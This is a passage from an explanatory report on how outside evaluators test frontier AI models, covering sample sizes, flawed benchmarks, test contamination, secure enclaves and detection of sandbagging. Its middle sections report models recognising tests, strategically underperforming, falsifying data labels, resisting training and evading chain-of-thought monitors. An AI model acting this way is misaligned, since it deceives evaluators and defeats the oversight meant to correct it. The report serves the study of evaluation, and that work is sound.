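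METR's data on GPT-5 give an idea of the proportions. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. Suppose the success rate is exactly 50% on every task in the mixed group. The between-task variance is then 1/6 and the within-task variance 1/12, which gives these standard errors:

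| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 6 | 180 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 7.5 |
| 180 | 1 | 180 | 3.7 |

Using six times as many tasks gives half the error of making six times as many attempts at each task, for the same total of 180 runs. But writing good tasks takes far more work than rerunning old ones, so evaluators often settle for repeats.

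AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps evaluators use fewer runs. AISI says it continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops once estimates are precise or stable enough. Organisers who use such a tool should fix the stopping rule in advance. Repeating the same tasks still can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between tasks.

The right standard error to report depends on the claim. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5's score on its virology test as 52.0% ± 0.3 points. If the 0.3 is the standard error over ten runs of the 322 questions, it describes how much the score would change if SecureBio ran the same questions again. The standard error is about 2.6 points, nearly nine times as large, when the score is used to estimate how the model would do on virology questions of this kind in general.

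Two models are easier to compare when they take the same test, because hard tasks are usually hard for both. The organiser can calculate the difference in score on each task and find the standard error of those differences, which removes much of the variation between tasks. Where tasks come in families of near-copies, the organiser should treat each family as the unit of analysis. METR's suite, for example, has about 230 tasks in about 80 families.

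### Three completions in ten against six in ten

In the UK institute's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the newer one is twice as good, even though it succeeded twice as often.

With so few attempts, the usual formula is unreliable, and an exact interval is better. Its lower limit is the success rate at which a result this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which a result this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10, it runs from 26% to 88%. The two ranges mostly overlap.

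Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so the organiser should test the difference directly with Fisher's exact test. Nine completions can be placed among 20 attempts in 167,960 ways. The first checkpoint gets three or fewer completions in 31,060 of them and six or more in another 31,060, so the p-value is 62,120 / 167,960 = 0.37. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons.

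With ten attempts per checkpoint, the newer one would have needed nine completions for a p-value below 0.05. The institute would need 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%.

These counts show that both checkpoints can complete this attack under the test conditions. A single success is enough to show this, provided someone has read the transcript and found no shortcut. The counts also make it somewhat more likely that the newer checkpoint is better, and other evidence, such as the number of steps each completed, may support that too. They don't show that it is twice as good, and a p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the two are equal.

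The intervals also do not apply to other networks. All 20 attempts were on one simulated network, so the sample contains only one task and the data cannot be used to estimate variance between tasks. The calculation assumes that the runs were independent.

A score of zero needs the same caution, because zero completions in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%.

Larger suites don't necessarily resolve small differences between models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. The institute has 95 such narrow tasks across four levels of difficulty. Even if all 95 were at the expert level, one attempt at each would give each model's score a standard error of nearly 5 points, so it is safer to describe the models as about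 equally good than to rank them.

### Faulty tasks and tests that run out

Repeating a test does not correct errors in its answer key. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. These errors had affected every earlier score on the test, but the error bars did not reflect them.

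OpenAI found similar trouble in SWE-bench Verified when it audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, because OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, but 82 problems are still about a sixth of the total. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model could then pass even a flawed test by reproducing the particular solution the test expects.

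A test with no errors can still become too easy. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Only five take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Under the variance formula, with the variances from the GPT-5 example, a pass rate on five tasks with six attempts at each has a standard error of 19 points, and 30 attempts at each would only lower it to 18. If a model passes all five, the curve has no failures at its upper end from which to estimate the limit of the model's ability. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update adds much longer tasks, but their length is harder to establish because few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test task.

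Faults in secret tests are more likely to go undetected because fewer people can check them. The maintainers of SWE-bench publish the transcripts behind its leaderboard. CAISI notes that when users discovered that agents could read future fixes in a project's saved history, outsiders could go back and work out how much this had affected the results. Outsiders can't do that for a secret virology test. Faults in public tests can also go unnoticed, though. The flawed cases in SWE-bench Verified were public for well over a year before OpenAI's audit.

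An organiser that has to keep its tasks secret can replace some of this scrutiny. It can publish the transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, as the US centre suggests. It can also pay a specialist who didn't help write the tasks to solve them without seeing the answer key. The specialist should start with the tasks that every model fails, because those tasks may be very hard or their answer keys may be wrong.

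## Detecting models that recognise the test or underperform

Faulty tasks and small samples distort a model's score however it approaches the test. A model can also distort its score if it recognises the test and changes its behaviour in response.

Recognising a test does not by itself invalidate a model's capability score, because a model that answers correctly has the knowledge whether or not it noticed the test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and refusal, since a sandbagging model has the ability but strategically suppresses it in some contexts. Sandbagging can only lower a score, so it casts doubt on reassuring results but not on alarming ones.

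Findings about behaviour are less reliable, because a model that acts more carefully whenever it detects signs of a test can get a good result without any plan to mislead anyone.

### How often models mention being tested

Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reproduces its findings. The snapshot's rate of strategic deception was 0%, against up to 12% on some tasks for the models Apollo compared it with. But the snapshot often identified the scenarios as tests in its reasoning, and in at least some cases it was more honest when it did so. Apollo therefore could not rule out that the low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

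According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic suspects a harmless mechanism, in which noticing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even if that is right, the test would overstate how well the model behaves when nothing reminds it of them. Anthropic's better argument is that the model behaved largely the same way in pilot use as it did in tests.

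Several testers have published rates at which models put their awareness into words:

| Model | Tester | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | 58% | 22% for Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute | 16.6% | 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | Apollo Research | 41.1% | 27.7% for GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding work | OpenAI | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

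The two results for Sonnet 4.5 differ by a factor of more than three, so these rates reflect the scenarios as much as the models. They also don't measure how well a model can spot a test. When the UK institute asked Sonnet 4.5 to sort tests from real use, the model did about as well as earlier ones, so it may only have mentioned its suspicions more often.

Training can make models more likely to recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Anthropic cannot fully explain why evaluation awareness increased in Sonnet 4.5, but expects the increase is related to expanded safety training on behaviours similar to those in the tests.

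### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which a model considers, in its chain of thought, how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result was supposed to mean. Astra's rates of both are higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's in some cases and lower in others. Another language model identifies both behaviours by reading the reasoning, and OpenAI notes that its judgements don't establish what caused the behaviour.

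OpenAI revised this part of the card on 9 September, six days after publishing it. It removed a chart comparing metrics, added examples, and stressed that its measurements cover only what the model writes down. It also added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone quoting the card should therefore give the version's date.

The 9.6% in the table comes from a simulation in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model write a new final turn. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced awareness of a test, Astra received 57% fewer. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, although unvoiced awareness still could. Models also voiced awareness of a test 0.76% of the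 time in the original traffic, which was genuine, so some of these remarks are false alarms.

Apollo was more cautious about its own results. It had access to Astra for three days, two of them with high throughput and a visible chain of thought. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra so often voiced awareness of being tested and the access period was short, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. It could not compare the two models' awareness because it never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

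In the UK institute's simulated supply-chain attacks, awareness of being tested may also have made Astra look worse than it is. The model often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The institute is running further experiments to measure how much this influenced Astra's actions.

### A blind trial of detection methods

The best evidence on detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models for a blue team to investigate. It trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Using the password later proved that these models still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the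 red team could give them odd habits to mislead the blue team.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers among five models without training any of them. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, the same number it would have got by labelling all five as sandbaggers.

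One blue team and a handful of models cannot give a general detection rate. The red team also built its sandbaggers to be hard to find, as a dishonest developer might. Models that start to sandbag by accident could be easier to catch. But 160 person-hours, or four people working full-time for a week, is about what a well-staffed evaluator could spend in a short testing window.

### Comparing prompts and incentives

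An evaluator with black-box access can change the apparent stakes of a test and check whether the score changes. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a design in which the model answers clearly harmless questions under two conditions. In one, it sees only the task. In the other, a note above each question presents it as part of a fictional dangerous-capability test and mentions that models scoring above a ceiling will have the capability removed. An honest model should do equally well in both.

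Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions with and without the note. With the note, 14 right answers become wrong and 4 wrong answers become right, so the score falls by 10 points. If the note made no difference, each of the 18 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Taylor and colleagues also used to confirm that their sandbaggers underperformed.

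Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed when clues in the prompt suggested that a high score would lead to unlearning (removal of the ability). This doesn't show that the model held back in ordinary capability tests, and Anthropic found no sign of deceptive or test-aware behaviour in a small review.

The comparison works less well on dangerous topics, because a model can recognise a question about altering a virus as a test even without a note. Scores can also change for trivial reasons. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends varying the templates, rewriting prompts to resemble ordinary use and adding null controls (changes that should have no effect). If a neutral heading also lowers the score by 10 points, the drop under the threatening note is little evidence that the model reacted to the threat.

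Another black-box check is to look for scores below chance, as clinical neuropsychologists do with patients who may be exaggerating their symptoms. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing, and will get 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tests. A score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform favour certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answer. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B put 58% of its answers on options E and F.

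Shuffling the answer options and counting how often the model picks each position takes almost no effort, so an organiser may as well do it, but it is unlikely to catch a capable model. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, still far above guessing. Taylor and colleagues found that black-box methods failed against models trained to imitate a weaker model's actual answers.

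### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can detect deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, but its success varies by model. When OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on the WMDP benchmark and hide it, the monitor caught nearly 100% of the questions the model had deliberately answered wrong. When Astra was given the same instruction, the monitor caught fewer than 11%. It caught none of Astra's sandbagging on a set of software tasks. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

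OpenAI had ordered Astra to underperform and to evade detection, so this result does not show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative. When OpenAI ordered it only to underperform, and told it that its reasoning was monitored, Astra didn't hide what it was doing. In a different test, where OpenAI had told Astra to attack a decoy, knowing about the monitor was enough to make the attacks harder to detect from the reasoning alone. A monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every successful attack. Seeing the actions helps much less with detecting sandbagging, because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same whether it is deliberate or a mistake.

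These results are part of what OpenAI calls "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The UK institute found related changes, with Astra following instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without writing any reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes. The institute warns that the model may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

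Evaluators without the raw chain of thought must rely on summaries that the developer's endpoint provides. In the UK institute's long cyber runs, up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing. An organiser should check how many are missing in the pilot, before planning an analysis that depends on them.

### Fine-tuning on the task

Training was the most effective method in the blind trial. A single correct demonstration of a test question brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that the model was holding back. This ambiguity hardly matters for a capability test, because the organiser wants the highest score the model can reach and can report the score after training without deciding why the first one was lower.

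The demonstration had to come from the same kind of task as the test. Training the model on other tasks, or training it not to refuse, did not remove or reveal the sandbagging. An organiser with a secret test of dangerous skills would therefore have to write at least one correct solution and usually send it to the developer's servers.

Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. Reinforcement learning is even less dependable, because the model learns from its own attempts and so can influence what it learns. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that specially trained models resisted reinforcement learning on several tests, including SecureBio's virology test, while maintaining their performance on unrelated tasks.

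### Inspecting activations

White-box access, which Apollo regards as essential for tests of deception, lets an evaluator look for signs that a model recognises a test even if it never writes this down. In the blind trial, deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests and did much better than reading transcripts. They also wrongly flagged honest models, partly because the red team had taught some of them habits such as using many double negatives. The blue team had contradictory evidence and no reliable way to tell which probe results to trust.

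Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only when it believed it was in a test. Steering its activations towards "real use" made it add the hints less often. In models without such a deliberate marker, the effects of steering vary in size and even direction.

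*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared six measures of evaluation awareness in open models and found that they were barely correlated. A low score on one measure is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised the test.

### Whether central hosting makes recognition easier

An organiser that tests every developer's models tends to reuse the same harness, with the same instructions, file names and tools. The developer's servers receive each prompt. If records of those prompts reach training data, or if the organiser publishes transcripts that later models are trained on, a new model could learn what that organiser's tests look like.

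Each step of this argument has some support. Models do notice incidental details. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, some checkpoints worked out from the name of a software setting that only one of five candidates was correct. Research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* suggests that models that learn about evaluations in training may act more safely even if they never mention a test. But none of this work compares a much-used harness with a new one, so the harm from central hosting is still a supposition.

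Spreading the tests among many organisers might not help much either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open-weight models and traced one family through its stages of training. It found that awareness was already present in the base model, before any training as an assistant, and that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) amplified it. A central organiser could at least measure how much its own harness contributes by running the same tasks in its usual harness and in a rewritten one, then comparing the scores and how often the models mention testing.

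### How far current models game their tests

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, is more optimistic. He told NPR there is "some pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for any very long-term goal beyond the task itself. OpenAI's replay of coding work is consistent with his view. Its most severe category is for behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan, and neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol was flagged for it in 54,218 tasks.

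OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. His warning is compatible with Mallen's statement, because Mallen describes what the evidence shows about today's models and Selsam doubts that the same methods will keep working. That doubt matters for the OpenAI replay, because its monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and Astra's reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's. Mallen himself says it is very difficult to make results hold outside the settings in which researchers tested a model.

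Sonnet 4.5's underperformance is a partial exception to Mallen's claim, because keeping an ability matters only after the test. But Apollo's prompt gave the model its reason to underperform. An organiser measuring capability can avoid this by leaving any mention of thresholds, retraining and release decisions out of everything the model reads, except in runs that test whether it reacts to them.

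## Keeping the tests and the model secret

In a hosted test, the developer's servers receive everything the model reads as readable text, so each question discloses a little of the test to the developer. An evaluator with deeper access to the model, who sees activations or internal reports, learns how the developer built it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs to protect both sides' secrets, and that existing methods neglect the evaluator's in particular.

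Test questions can easily get into training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and another that found leaked questions inflated scores more for larger models.

Some tests would also be dangerous to publish, because a question about why a virus culture failed, together with the correct answer, is laboratory advice. The transcripts can be more dangerous than the tests, since a helpful-only model's successful runs may contain complete instructions that nobody had written down before. An evaluator should guard the transcripts at least as carefully as the tests.

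### Zero data retention

Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the company that serves a model promises not to store the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. ARC Prize requires one from every provider it tests. It still calls the tasks it sends to these outside endpoints "semi-private", because it accepts that a few may leak over time. It also has a fully private set, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "theoretically free from leakage". To limit leaks further, ARC Prize releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, before the old tasks have had much time to leak. Virology questions are harder to replace that often, because only a few specialists can write them.

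A retention agreement doesn't hide the prompts from the developer, and the evaluator can't check that the developer has deleted them. Copies could also survive in crash reports, the logs of a service that relays the requests, or records kept to detect misuse. The evaluator should ask about each of these, especially the misuse records, because a misuse monitor is likely to flag prompts that test for dangerous skills.

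### SecureBio's rules

According to its published practices, SecureBio expects developers to see some of its tasks and tries to limit what they could gain from them. Its main check is the holdout set, the extra tasks that it shares with nobody. But a holdout task becomes less secret the first time an evaluator runs it through a developer's endpoint. The industry consortium MLCommons goes further with its safety benchmark AILuminate by keeping a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed. An evaluator with enough tasks could divide its holdout set into batches and use a new batch for each important test.

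SecureBio also checks whether tasks have leaked to the public and adds canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters, to its tests. If a canary string appears on a website, a test file has leaked. If a model can complete the string from its first half, the model has probably trained on a file containing it. Canary strings don't reveal a leak if someone copies only the question. They also don't mark the developer's logs unless the harness sends them with every prompt, which could let the model detect that it is being tested.

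When SecureBio runs its private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and other scoring information and reports only summary statistics. A developer therefore can't find out which tasks its model failed and train on them, but it also can't point out questions with wrong answer keys. These rules can't protect a test that the developer runs itself, as Anthropic has done with the virology test, because the developer needs some way to score the answers. The holdout comparison matters most for such tests.

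SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its tests, because a developer that kept the questions could still pay specialists to answer them. It can change or refuse an evaluation if a company's protections against harmful use are inadequate. It also withholds hazardous material from its reports. To decide what is hazardous, it uses a set of biological requests that models should refuse, or consults academics, civil society and governments.

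### How large a holdout gap has to be

Suppose an evaluator has 300 ordinary questions that it has been sending to a developer's endpoint for a year, and 100 holdout questions that no outsider has seen. A new model answers 66% of the ordinary questions and 54% of the holdout questions correctly. With one attempt at each question, the standard error of this 12-point gap is:

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 300 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 100) = 5.7 percentage points

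A gap is unlikely to be due to chance if it exceeds about two standard errors, or 11 points, so a 12-point gap is only just large enough. If memorised answers caused the whole gap, the model must have memorised about 26% of the ordinary questions, since 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.54 = 0.66. Memorising 10% of them would add only 4.6 points, and the evaluator would usually miss it.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small holdout set. With 3,000 ordinary questions instead of 300, the gap would still have to reach 10 points. Adding 200 holdout questions would lower that threshold to 8 points.

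The holdout questions may also be harder. To check this, the evaluator can run an older model that finished training before anyone sent out the questions. Suppose it scores 50% on the ordinary set and 46% on the holdout set. Contamination can't explain the older model's 4-point gap, so only 8 points of the new model's gap remain unexplained. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of those 8 points is also about 8, and the evidence of contamination disappears. Comparing the models question by question would make the estimate somewhat more precise. Writing all the questions together and assigning them to the two sets at random is better, because the standard error then already allows for differences in difficulty.

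### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI owned much of FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's money and on which OpenAI had just announced a record score. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and has their statements and solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

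Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch AI concedes it could have told them that the sponsor was an AI company. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI mentions a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

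Even if OpenAI kept its promise, a developer that has the problems can raise its model's score without training on them, by using them to choose between checkpoints or adjust its harness.

Epoch AI promised better disclosure and prepared a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions. Sharing the statements reveals less than it seems to, because OpenAI's servers receive them whenever Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model. For Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, Epoch AI kept back both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in two runs, five of them from the held-out set. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI didn't have and 11% of those it did, whereas contamination would produce the opposite pattern. But with only eight solved problems, a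 small effect could go unnoticed. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, which has had 338 problems since June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### What developers risk by giving access

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, held three workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists to map the risks on the developer's side. Google supported the project. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven:

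- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by adding a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** someone finds a way around the safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out by mistake.
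- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access stays open after the test and someone exploits it.

Their matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, and "low" means the access contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, and a dash means they gave no rating.

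| Access | Model theft | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
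| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest form of access overall, but they call their ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of their real examples involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

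Most of the recommended protections are ordinary security practice, including the expiring accounts and narrow permissions ("least privilege") that Charnock and colleagues also propose. Evaluators should log in with hardware keys, and someone should work through a checklist to close everything when the test ends. The developer is responsible for the technical controls, and both sides are responsible for the contractual ones. Evaluators should also have rules for storing transcripts, and pass a security assessment before they get access.

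An audit trail that protects the model can also expose the test questions to the developer. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries, partly to catch anyone copying the model. A developer that does this thoroughly will read the questions, which defeats the purpose of a retention agreement. As a compromise, the developer could record only the account, the time and the number of tokens, while the evaluator keeps the full transcripts and hands them over if something goes wrong.

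Working on the developer's premises keeps the weights and documents in the building, but it has a similar drawback because the evaluator's tasks run on the developer's computers. On-site work therefore suits interviews, document reviews and studies of activations better than testing with secret questions.

### How a secure enclave works

The two sides could instead give both secrets to a neutral party. NIST offers this in its AITE programme, where it protects the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. For a frontier model, the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret.

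*TRUCE* (2024) describes both this arrangement and one in which hardware takes the place of the neutral party. The hardware is a secure enclave, a protected environment whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. A test in an enclave goes roughly as follows:

1. One party rents a machine and loads the software that both have agreed on. It can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
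2. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs the fingerprints with a secret key that only it holds.
3. Each party requests this signed report and supplies a random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. It checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the fingerprints with those it gets by building the same software from public source code. This check is called attestation.
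4. The report also contains an encryption key that the enclave has just created. The developer uses it to send the weights, and the evaluator uses it to send the questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. Each party approves the code that the other wants to run.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases only the output that both have agreed to, and shuts down. The key to its memory disappears with it.

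Approving the code is difficult because the developer may want to hide how its model runs, and hidden code could send the test questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out the sensitive parts. A program then checks that those parts use only functions from an approved list, such as basic arithmetic on arrays, none of which can send data out.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a protocol in which the enclave releases only a single overall score and a signed record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. If the developer later served the model from an enclave too, customers could verify that they were using the model that earned the score. Outsiders can't check this for closed models today. But an evaluator that receives only a score can't check the transcripts for refusals, broken tools or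 cheating.

### Three pilots and their costs

| Year | Participants | Model | Test | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenMined, with staff of the UK institute and Anthropic | GPT-2, as a stand-in | Five rows of a public biology dataset | A graphics processor (GPU) on Microsoft's Azure |
| 2025 | Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | An ordinary processor on Amazon's cloud |
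| 2026 | Google, OpenMined, MLCommons, the evaluation institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Secret prompts from MLCommons and the Singapore institute | A GPU on Google's cloud |

The non-profit OpenMined develops PySyft, the software used in the first and third pilots. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial protected no real secrets, because both the model and the questions were public.

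Encryption itself slows recent GPUs only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5% for their set-up, citing NVIDIA, which makes the chips.

The pilot by Schnabl and colleagues was far more expensive because their enclave had no GPU. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. Using an enclave roughly doubled the price, and the lack of a GPU multiplied it by another 22. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the GPU.

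When Google announced the 2026 pilot, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues are more cautious in their technical report. AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict, because rewriting the model's software with only open-source parts would have taken too much work. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact builds of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

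An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. In this pilot, the cloud provider was also the company that was not supposed to see the questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that such hardware is not designed to withstand a physical attacker, so it matters who has the machine. Microsoft's cloud was a more neutral host for the 2024 trial, but Google may be reluctant to put Gemini's weights in a competitor's data centre. Even so, the pilot protected the questions much better than a retention agreement does, because a forgotten log file could no longer expose them.

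### What still limits enclaves

Human coordination took up most of the time in the 2024 trial. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer and computing. Half an hour is short for one run, but if both sides must approve all new code, each repair to the harness needs another review. At that pace, ten repairs would take nearly five hours of everyone's time in a five-day window. Legal agreements take additional time.

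Model size is another obstacle. The 2026 pilot ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its parameters. Trask and colleagues describe enclaves that span many machines as the next milestone. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in such a setup could reveal something about the model's design.

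None of the three pilots tested an agent. An agent's sandbox would have to run inside the enclave too, or the agent's commands would have to cross the enclave's boundary. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make hacking tests safer, because if a model tampered with its sandbox, the fingerprints would no longer match and the machine would stop. This seems doubtful, since the chip takes the fingerprints as the software loads, and a later break-in would not necessarily change them.

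Secrecy also prevents the developer from supervising the test. If it can't see the prompts, it can't notice an evaluator misusing a helpful-only model, or a thief using the evaluator's account. Developers will probably be more willing to accept this secrecy when the test is a fixed list of questions for a model with its safeguards on, because they could limit the damage by capping the number of questions.

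## Publishing the results and judging a published report

An evaluator that has tested an unreleased model usually needs the developer's permission to publish what it found. Anyone judging its report therefore needs to know both how the evaluator ran the test and what the developer could have removed.

### OpenAI's contract terms

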